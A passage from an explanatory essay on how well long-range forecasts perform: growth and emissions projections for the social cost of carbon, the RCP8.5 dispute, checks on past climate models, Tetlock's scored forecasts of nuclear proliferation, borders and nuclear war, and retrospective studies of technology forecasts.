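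In simulations, the model gives a median growth rate for world income per person of 2.0% a year over the next century, with a 67% interval of 1.1% to 3.0%. Income per person would triple in 100 years at the bottom of that interval and grow nineteenfold at the top.

The width of the interval depends partly on judgement. A Bayesian model needs a *prior*, the distribution a statistician assumes before looking at the data. Müller and colleagues found that more than a century of data hardly altered their prior for how much the growth rate of the common path drifts. When they tried a prior that allowed more drift, the interval widened and the median fell.

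They also ran *backtests*, applying the method to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. With data up to 1977, the forecasts of how countries would do relative to the common path were too high. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their forecast range, where only a quarter should have been. The backtests from 1987 and 1997 came out reasonably well. No backtest covered more than 40 years, and together they provide only six overlapping forecasts of the common path, which matters most for world income. A proper test of 74-year forecasts would need many separate periods of that length, but the data contain only one.

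### What the agreement is worth

The survey and the statistical model have almost the same median and a similar spread. This agreement is less impressive than it would be if they were independent, because both draw on the same history. In Müller and colleagues' data, the typical country's income per person grew by 2.1% a year. Economists know this history, and someone who expected that rate to continue would give nearly the same answer as either study.

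As with countries' fertility, errors cancel much less when they are correlated. If each forecast has a typical error of 1.1 points, averaging the two would reduce it to 0.78 with independent errors, but only to 1.07 with a correlation of 0.9. Nobody can measure this correlation for growth to 2100, but it is probably high. If something without precedent speeds up or stops growth this century, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

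The agreement is better evidence about the spread of possible growth rates than about their average. Christensen and colleagues concluded that studies of climate change assume far too little uncertainty about growth. That conclusion requires only that growth can vary as much as it has before, even if average growth in the twenty-first century differs from that in the twentieth.

### Combining the two for the social cost of carbon

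Governments need growth forecasts to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long, the calculation has to cover two or three centuries. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, built probability distributions for the whole period by combining statistical models with interviews.

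Researchers interviewed ten specialists in economic growth for about two hours each. The specialists first gave ranges for eleven quantities whose true values the researchers already knew, and the researchers gave more weight to the forecasts of those who did well. Each specialist then gave percentiles for income per person in the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Most thought that growth would be slower than in the past hundred years. Their combined distribution had a lower median and a narrower range than the model of Müller and colleagues, so the specialists were not simply repeating the historical trend.

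To combine the statistical model's forecast with the specialists', the researchers took 2,000 simulated growth paths from the model and changed the probability of each path, but not the path itself. For example, if 500 of the 2,000 paths have growth above some rate, the model gives such growth a 25% chance. If the target is 15%, the probability of each of those paths falls from 0.05% to 0.03%, and the other 1,500 paths share the remaining 85%. The target is a weighted average of the model's distribution and the specialists'. The specialists' weight rises linearly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, so it is about 41% in 2100.

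The researchers also dropped some of the most extreme simulated paths, partly because no country in the historical data had grown or shrunk so fast for so long. They excluded the answers of one specialist who had included events that would end civilisation. Such events were outside the survey's scope, and including them pulled the combined distribution towards extreme values. Both exclusions are reasonable in an analysis of ordinary regulations, but because of them the distributions should not be taken as evidence that a collapse, or growth far beyond anything in the records, is unlikely.

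### Much faster growth from AI

The specialists Rennert and colleagues interviewed in 2019 and 2020 most often named rapid technological progress as the main reason growth might be high. They still considered sustained growth above 4% a year highly unlikely.

A more recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), compares the views of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a strong record, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, which is above the usual long-run forecast of 1.7% but similar to recent growth. The experts expected growth of around 4% a year if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. A summary by the researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), gives 3.5% by 2050.

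These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which are for income per person worldwide, but they suggest that most economists expect AI to raise growth by at most one or two percentage points. Growth of 4% instead of 2% would make the economy about 60% larger after 25 years. That is a large difference, but the experts' answers do not imply a break with economic history. The median does not show how many respondents thought much faster growth was possible.

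According to the summary, only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts came from different views about AI's capabilities, so better knowledge of how fast AI will advance would apparently resolve little of the disagreement. Respondents who imagined the same AI systems still disagreed about how those systems would affect the economy.

### Should emissions scenarios have probabilities?

Carbon emissions are harder to forecast than growth, because they also depend on technology and policy. They equal population times income per person times emissions per dollar of income. If population grows from 8.3 to 10.2 billion by 2100 and income per person grows by 2% a year, the world economy will be 5.3 times as large. Emissions per dollar would then have to fall by 81%, or 2.2% a year, to keep total emissions at today's level. If income per person grows by 3% a year, they would have to fall by 91%, or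 3.2% a year.

Climate researchers have usually dealt with this by writing scenarios. In a set of slides, Van Vuuren and Riahi, who work on such scenarios, contrast two approaches. In a probabilistic study, researchers estimate a best guess and a range for each model input, then use the model to calculate the same for emissions. In a storyline study, they describe several futures and choose inputs that fit each one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, took the storyline approach in 2000, when it published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was.

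The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to leaving out probabilities. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of the argument, decision-makers who receive no probabilities will make up their own, without the techniques experts have for controlling known biases. *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) argued instead that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. The IPCC reports that those who share this view call the uncertainty "deep", because researchers don't know, or don't agree on, which models and parameters are right, so an expert's probabilities may misrepresent what is known.

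Schneider correctly predicted that users would assign their own probabilities to scenarios that came without them. For its first estimates of the social cost of carbon, the US government treated five such scenarios as equally likely. Only one of the five included future climate policy, so the government in effect gave such policy a 20% chance. Rennert and colleagues report that a National Academies panel found no rationale for this weighting.

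Experts might not do much better. Rennert and colleagues also surveyed ten specialists in energy and climate policy. Assuming middling economic growth, each specialist's median forecast of annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 fell between 15 billion tonnes, less than half of current emissions, and 45 billion tonnes, over 30% above them. The specialists had done well on test questions with known answers, but their scores could not be used to tell who was right about climate policy in 2050. Grubler and Nakicenovic could reasonably say that an average of such different views looks more precise than it is.

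Emissions are also hard to forecast because they depend partly on what governments decide. A government choosing its climate policy has no use for the probability that it will pick a particular option, but it does need to know what other countries are likely to do, since the damage from an extra tonne depends on how much everyone else emits. Rennert and colleagues dealt with this by asking experts to forecast emissions under all expected policies except the one under analysis. This seems a sensible compromise, and publishing the individual answers alongside the average lets users see how far the experts disagree.

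### The quarrel over RCP8.5

The dispute became practical over RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted in the early 2010s. The number is the pathway's *radiative forcing* in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. A later scenario, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same level. Neither has an official probability, but many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast.

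Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, because the pathway requires a huge expansion of coal that had become increasingly implausible. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in *PNAS* that total global carbon dioxide emissions between 2005 and 2020 had been within 1% of the pathway, and that the pathway remained useful up to the middle of the century. They could both be right about their main point, because the pathways differ little in their first 15 years, so a close match over that period is weak evidence about coal use in 2100. Designers of scenarios for the newest climate models have since chosen a highest pathway with lower emissions than SSP5-8.5.

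Studies that attached probabilities reached very different conclusions. Christensen and colleagues put the chance of exceeding the greenhouse gas concentrations in RCP8.5 at more than 35%. In the projections of Rennert and colleagues, published three years later, emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 are above the 99th percentile until the middle of the next century. The difference between concentrations and emissions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

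Neither group expected especially fast growth, so growth doesn't explain their disagreement either. Christensen and colleagues put their wide range of growth rates into DICE, an economic model of climate change that Nordhaus developed. Rennert and colleagues asked specialists about emissions directly and told them to allow for future policy and technology. Several said that fast growth would raise emissions until at least 2050 but would then probably lead to rapid and complete decarbonisation. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about emissions per dollar of output, though their probabilities don't show which group is right.

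### Checking old climate models

A climate model projects how much the world will warm if emissions follow a given path. Such projections can be checked even though actual emissions almost never match the path exactly. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observations up to 2017, or up to the year in which the projection ended.

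They first compared projected warming with observed warming over time. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

This comparison mixes two kinds of error. A modeller may have assumed the wrong emissions, or the model may get the climate's response to them wrong. To isolate the response, the researchers divided warming by the increase in forcing over the same period:

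implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that a doubling would cause. If a model projects 1.0°C of warming from an extra 2 watts, but the world warms by 0.75°C from an extra 1.5 watts, its projection is a third too high. Both imply 1.85°C of warming from a doubling, however, so the model's physics passes this test.

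On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988, which critics have often cited as a failure. It overestimated warming by about 54%, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because of methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Some of that excess may arise because the projected temperatures are for air everywhere, while the observed temperatures at sea are for water. The researchers put that bias at about 7%.

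Separating the errors can also reveal flaws in a model that projected temperature accurately. Several projections from the 1970s got the temperature right partly by luck. They omitted the time that oceans take to absorb heat, which made the response too strong, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed warming but failed the test of response.

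Hansen's lowest scenario failed both tests, although it came from the same model as his middle one. Dividing warming by forcing is misleading in that scenario, because forcing stops rising after 2000 while the simulated oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases. The method is therefore reliable only when actual conditions are reasonably close to the assumed ones. "Consistent" is also a lenient standard where observations are uncertain. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The 17 projections are also not independent, because some share a model and all cover much the same decades.

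Even so, the results are good evidence that the models had the physics roughly right, and that some of the largest errors came from assumptions about future emissions. Anyone can check a conditional forecast this way when its condition failed, if the forecaster recorded the assumed inputs, someone measured the actual ones, and there is a reliable way to adjust for the difference. Demographers can do something similar by rerunning an old projection with the actual birth rates.

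Economists would find it much harder to check the forecast that growth will be 4% if AI advances rapidly. If AI advances slowly, nobody will observe the growth that rapid progress would have caused. Economists also have no established rule, like the one linking warming to forcing, for calculating that growth from the growth that did occur.

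## Nuclear proliferation, borders and nuclear war: forecasts scored after 25 years

Forecasts of which governments will build nuclear weapons or lose territory depend on judgement, because there is no model for them comparable to the one physicists use to calculate roughly how much a given increase in forcing will warm the planet. Old forecasts of such events can rarely be scored. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a summary of Open Philanthropy's review, Luke Muehlhauser notes that the forecasters seldom gave probabilities.

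The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, as a sideline to his research on political experts. Both groups forecast nuclear proliferation over 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes over the same periods, and nuclear war up to a century ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

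Four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as specialists on proliferation because they said much of their career had involved nuclear weapons. Nine in 1997 counted as specialists on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists. Most participants spent about an hour on 63 proliferation forecasts, or about a minute each.

### Choosing the questions

The researchers wanted questions that were easier than naming the American president of 2022 in 1997, but harder than predicting whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They therefore chose slow-moving variables, defined as those that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate from the slope, soil and foundations how fast the risk rises.

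The proliferation question was how likely each candidate was to officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test. The researchers listed 21 candidates in each of the two years. Most were countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly start one. India was on the 1988 list even though it had exploded a device in 1974, because it had not declared itself a nuclear power. India and Pakistan carried out tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. India was on only one list and Pakistan and North Korea were on both, so the event happened in 5 of 42 cases, a base rate of 12%.

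Forty questions were about borders, covering possible secessions and disputes between neighbours. The researchers counted a change in nine of them, or 23%, including the break-up of Sudan and the changes to the border between Russia and Ukraine. Some of their verdicts are debatable. For example, they count a secession from Ethiopia, although Eritrea had already become independent in 1993.

Both base rates depend on which places the researchers listed. If they had asked about all of the world's 200 or so countries, three new nuclear powers would have meant a base rate of about 1.5%, and a forecaster could have scored very well by answering zero every time. The lists also contain only places that already looked like candidates, so the results show how well people could rank them, but not whether they could have foreseen a complete surprise.

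### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the participants with a rule that always gives the base rate for the period. If the base rate is *b*, the rule's average Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*), or about 0.10 for proliferation over 25 years. This benchmark is demanding because it uses base rates that nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All periods |
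|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Proliferation, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Proliferation, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Specialists forecast proliferation clearly better than generalists did and, beyond five years, much better than the base rate. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, the event did not happen in 23% of cases, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but the small difference between them could easily be due to chance.

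The researchers' test overstates the evidence for the specialists' advantage on proliferation. It found that the advantage would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but it treated 42 questions over three periods as 126 separate cases. Those cases overlap, because a country that declares itself a nuclear power within five years has also done so within 10 and 25. All the events also come from only three countries.

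The researchers estimate that the Brier score rose by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 for proliferation, and conclude that error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. Since they rounded both figures before dividing, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7. Scores also worsen over longer periods simply because more events happen. The benchmark's score rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics. Relative to the benchmark, forecasts of borders went from about a third better to about a tenth better, while the specialists' forecasts of proliferation went from no better to twice as good.

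Results are similar on another measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentators, reports that the specialists' AUC on proliferation fell only from 0.98 over 5 years to 0.97 over 25, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

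These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Pakistan, on the 1997 list, was the only country to declare itself a nuclear power within five years of a forecast. According to the reply, a government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. The 82% apparently means that nine of the 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

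### Why expertise helped with one topic and not the other

The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries show where the specialists gained their advantage:

| Country | Specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
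| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Generalists gave about 50% to each of the five leading suspects, while specialists distinguished Iraq from the three countries that went on to test nuclear weapons. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away (it tested nine years later), and that Israel and the United States would make it hard for anyone in the Middle East to build a bomb.

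In the commentary *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?* (2024), the political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists were reasoning like neorealists, who hold that no higher authority protects states, so a state with dangerous neighbours will eventually want its own bomb. This view should lead people to overestimate the risk from places such as Japan and Taiwan, and the generalists did give them higher figures than the specialists did. However, it should also have led the generalists to give high figures for India and Pakistan, but theirs were lower than the specialists'. A simpler explanation seems to be that the generalists knew less about each country and so gave less extreme answers.

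In *What is predictable?* (2024), Daniel Treisman attributes the difference between the topics to what he calls causal regularity. Expertise helps most when events follow a pattern that is stable enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Building a bomb has fairly well-defined requirements, while borders change for too many reasons. Poast adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that people who rely on the news tend to underestimate how difficult it is to make a nuclear weapon, but can follow a border dispute about as well as a specialist. These explanations are plausible, but Treisman and Poast proposed them after seeing the results, and two topics are too few to test them.

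### Averaging the forecasts

The researchers also drew groups of participants at random and averaged each group's answers. These averages did better than a typical group member and most individuals, and averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts.

A group's average forecast is mathematically certain to do better than a typical member, because its Brier score (lower is better) equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two people give 20% and 60% to an event that happens. They score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, but their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36, which is lower by the variance of 0.04. The average forecast is not guaranteed to do better than *most* members, and when it does, this suggests that much of their disagreement was random error.

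A more elaborate method starts from the base rate and tries to infer from people's answers how much private information each of them has. It did best on the 5- and 10-year forecasts, but simple averaging did slightly better on the 25-year ones. The researchers think that participants had little private information about the more distant period, so combining their answers mostly removed noise. They also gave the elaborate method base rates that they calculated afterwards, which no forecaster could have had.

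### Adding up risk over many years

Forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years should fit together. Let *f* be the probability of a nuclear war in any one year. The chance of getting through a year without one is 1 − *f*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is 1 − *f* multiplied by itself *T* times. The *cumulative risk*, the probability of at least one war in the period, is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

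If the risk is 1% every year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who add up the yearly figures get 100%, which is too high, and people who stay close to the one-year figure give estimates that are far too low.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent, so a peaceful year doesn't change the estimate for the next. If the risk changes over time in a known way, the forecaster can multiply each year's chance of survival instead. Independence is a bigger problem, because it fails whenever she is unsure what the yearly risk is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be zero or 2%. Each peaceful year then makes it more likely that the risk is zero. Her estimate of the risk is 1% for the first year, but for the century it is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%.

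Tetlock and colleagues used the formula to extend each participant's five-year forecast to 10 and 25 years. Someone who gives 20% for five years, for example, should give 36% for 10 and 67% for 25. The actual answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for simple addition. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts by less than the formula implied. The researchers suspect *anchoring*, or staying too close to one's first number, but people who were unsure of the yearly risk should also have given forecasts below the formula's.

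The answer scale makes this test hard to interpret. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and participants were told to answer zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A person who believed that a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in five years would have answered zero, and the formula then gives zero for 25 years as well. But her actual belief compounds to 18% over 25 years, so she would have answered 0.2 for that period and looked inconsistent despite correct arithmetic.

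The researchers also suggest that more coherent forecasters are more accurate, because proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. But their regression showed no significant effect of expertise on how far people departed from it.

### Nuclear war by 2097

In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use at least one nuclear weapon in combat, not counting a warning shot. The average answers were:

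| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (to 2007) | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years (to 2022) | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years (to 2047) | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years (to 2097) | 40% | 42% |

The specialists gave lower probabilities for the first two periods, though with so few people the gap at 25 years could be chance (*p* = 0.16). Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat before 2022, so the specialists have better scores so far. Those scores do not help narrow the long-run estimate, because the specialists' figures for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same as everyone else's.

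The comparison changes slightly if we take the 25 peaceful years into account. The specialists gave a 29% chance (40% minus 11%) of a first use between 2022 and 2097. Dividing this by the 89% chance they gave of reaching 2022 without one makes the risk for those 75 years 33%. The same calculation for the others gives 29%. If we treat each group's average as one person's opinion, the specialists were less worried than the others about the period to 2022 but slightly more worried about the years after it.

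Their better scores are also weak evidence of skill. The forecasts were scored against a single outcome, in which no nuclear war happened, so whoever gave the lowest probability ranks first. A participant who answered zero without thinking would have a perfect score.

Participants' opinions about deterrence predicted their long-range forecasts much better than their expertise did. They rated on a nine-point scale whether nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.77 with their forecasts for the next 100 years. Specialists and others gave almost the same average rating. The forecasts for 2097 seem largely to reflect a general view of deterrence that the past 25 years have hardly tested.

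### Scoring histories that did not happen

Iran did not become a declared nuclear power by 2022, though many good forecasters thought it would. The researchers changed some of the outcomes and rescored the forecasts to see how much their results depended on such near misses. This shows how easily a ranking could change, but not how likely the alternative outcomes were.

If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the proliferation specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, from an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43. Effect size here is the average gap between the groups' scores, divided by how much that gap varies between questions. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired them too, the effect size would have fallen to 0.36. On borders, the groups would still have scored about equally if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away.

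A nuclear war would have reversed the ranking on the nuclear-war questions. The researchers averaged each group's scores over 10 and 25 years:

| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| First use between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| First use between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

This must happen whenever the people with the best record gave a disaster a lower probability than everyone else. Forecasters can therefore earn a good record in years without a disaster even if they badly underestimated the risk of one.

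The researchers recommend the *logarithmic score* for such questions. If the stated probability is *q*, the penalty is −ln(*q*) when the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) when it does not. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but it separates very small probabilities more clearly when the event happens. Suppose two people give a catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and nearly 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty.

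Under the Brier score, stating 0.01% when the real chance is 1% worsens a forecaster's expected score by about 0.0001, the same as stating 51% when the real chance is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake worsens the expected score about 180 times as much as the second. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a reason to work out whether the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

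The logarithmic scoring rule has less effect in practice than this suggests. The researchers had to replace every forecast of zero with 1% to avoid infinite penalties, so they cannot tell from their data who thought nuclear war very unlikely and who thought it almost impossible. As long as no catastrophe occurs, whoever stated the lowest probability scores best under the logarithmic rule, as under the Brier score.

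### Skeptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their results as evidence in a dispute between two camps. *Radical skeptics* hold that forecasting politics decades ahead is futile, because tiny events can change the course of history and nobody can detect them in time. They attribute forecasters' successes to luck. *Moderate meliorists* think that some things are much more predictable than others, since political systems often return to a stable state after a disturbance, and that researchers can find out which forecasters and methods work best.

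Skeptics can fairly object that the researchers picked easy questions. The researchers concede that they chose topics on which forecasters had a chance, but deny that the specialists merely recognised harmless countries. They report that the specialists still did better when the comparison covered only the three countries that went nuclear. That comparison is a poor test, because someone who gave every country a 100% chance of going nuclear would win it. A more persuasive result is that the specialists kept their advantage when the researchers added other serious suspects that never built a bomb, such as Iran and Iraq.

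The results on borders are awkward for meliorists. Generalists worked under the same rushed conditions as specialists, so the rush is a weak explanation. Meliorists can argue that political science has found fewer durable rules about secession than about building bombs. That is reasonable as long as they identify in advance the other topics on which they expect specialists to do well.

Meliorists can reply to skeptics that luck does not easily explain why the specialists gave higher probabilities to the countries that went nuclear and lower ones to most of the others. A skeptic can answer that this happened once, with three countries, during a fairly calm period. The researchers also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to 100 years, where the proliferation specialists still do better than someone who always says 50%. This should not persuade a skeptic, because the curve is based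 on only three forecast periods and eventually approaches a Brier score of 1, which a forecaster gets only by being certain and wrong every time.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, has a different objection, which applies even if people are good at yes-or-no forecasts. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued against using single-number forecasts for pandemics and other *fat-tailed* risks, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total damage. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the mathematics. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a war kills more than *x* people. The expected number of deaths from wars that kill more than *K* people is

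*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards.

A yes-or-no forecast estimates only *P*(*K*), the probability of a war that kills more than *K* people, but the expected number of deaths also depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. If doubling the death toll makes a war one-eighth as likely, the expected number of deaths is 15,000. If doubling it makes a war 47% as likely, the expected number is about 122,000, although the yes-or-no forecast is still 1%. Taleb and colleagues think that the probability falls even more slowly for wars, so slowly that the expected number is infinite. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, which makes the true expected number finite, but the largest possible wars would still account for most of it.

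Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, had already replied to the earlier paper that forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure such tails. They also pointed out that a government cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, so anyone who recommends precautions against only some threats is relying on an unstated estimate of probability. They argued that it is better to state these estimates and try to improve them. But they accepted that methods for improving forecasts probably help less as events become rarer, and said that nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

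Taleb and colleagues ask what a government would do differently if its estimate of the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. It would probably change very little, but Tetlock, Lu and Mellers give a better example, a president who learns in the autumn of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has risen from 1% to 10%. A change that large could matter. Governments also need to know the likely size of a disaster, though, and a good record on small yes-or-no questions does not show that someone can estimate it. This is less of a problem for forecasts of human extinction, because a yes-or-no question about extinction already covers the largest possible number of deaths.

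Poast also objects to yes-or-no questions because good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so the peace between Western European powers does not refute him. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues agree that a government would learn more from how sanctions change the chance of an Iranian bomb than from the chance alone. But sanctions will either be imposed or not, so at least one of the two conditional forecasts can never be scored.

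The researchers want both camps to state their predictions before the next study, so that neither can explain away every result. A skeptic might expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, with an effect size of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A meliorist might expect an effect size of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Taken at face value, these figures and the measured effects mean that the proliferation result of 0.40 favours the meliorist by about 800 to 1, while the border result favours the skeptic by about 6 to 1. No skeptic would accept the 800 to 1 figure, since the researchers chose the topics and the calculation ignores the small number of countries. The researchers suggest that each camp nominate questions it expects the other to find difficult. Even if such a tournament had begun in 2024, its 25-year forecasts could not be scored until 2049.

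## Technology forecasts checked decades later

Tetlock and colleagues wrote their questions in advance and asked for probabilities. Technology forecasts rarely come with either, so researchers who check them have to search old books and reports for statements about the future, decide what each one meant, find out what happened, and count how many came true. Four such studies found success rates from 14% to 76% for long-range forecasts, and much of that spread probably comes from how the researchers chose and graded the forecasts.

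### Four studies

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, judged every forecast by when the event happened, counting it as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38% to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones. The rule doesn't explain the drop, because the margin widens with the horizon, from three years either side for a ten-year forecast to six for a twenty-year one.

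Mullins (2018), who had worked on the earlier study, applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* to forecasts of ten years or more about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. This time the success rate was 35% overall and 37% for technology, and it hardly changed with the forecast horizon, at 34% for ten years and 36% for more than twenty. The steep decline in the earlier study may therefore be specific to the forecasts that Fye and colleagues collected.

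*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by the end of the century in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. A panel of eight experts judged about 45% of these forecasts correct. Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army's research laboratory, took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements.

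| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 in six fields, 10 years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Good average rating from eight judges | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–30 years ahead | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

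Forecasts about computers and information did best in three of the studies. Albright's judges accepted about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications, and under 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for sensors, networks and cyberwarfare, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found computers and robots easier to forecast. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. That is plausible, but extending a trend only helps a forecaster who knows it will last.

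### Which statements count

Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could determine the outcomes of only 435. The true success rate is between 20%, if all the others failed, and 63%, if they all succeeded.

Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to grade. They also removed qualifications, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". The remaining statements varied greatly in difficulty. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, a safe prediction in the late 1990s, and another was that soldiers would wear armoured exoskeletons. Some statements contradicted each other. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. The 76% is therefore an average over forecasters who disagreed, and it does not show how well any one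 of them did.

A list of forecasts also leaves out whatever the forecasters failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this as a profound limitation, since a country can lose a war to a weapon that nobody predicted.

### Who judges, and how near is near enough

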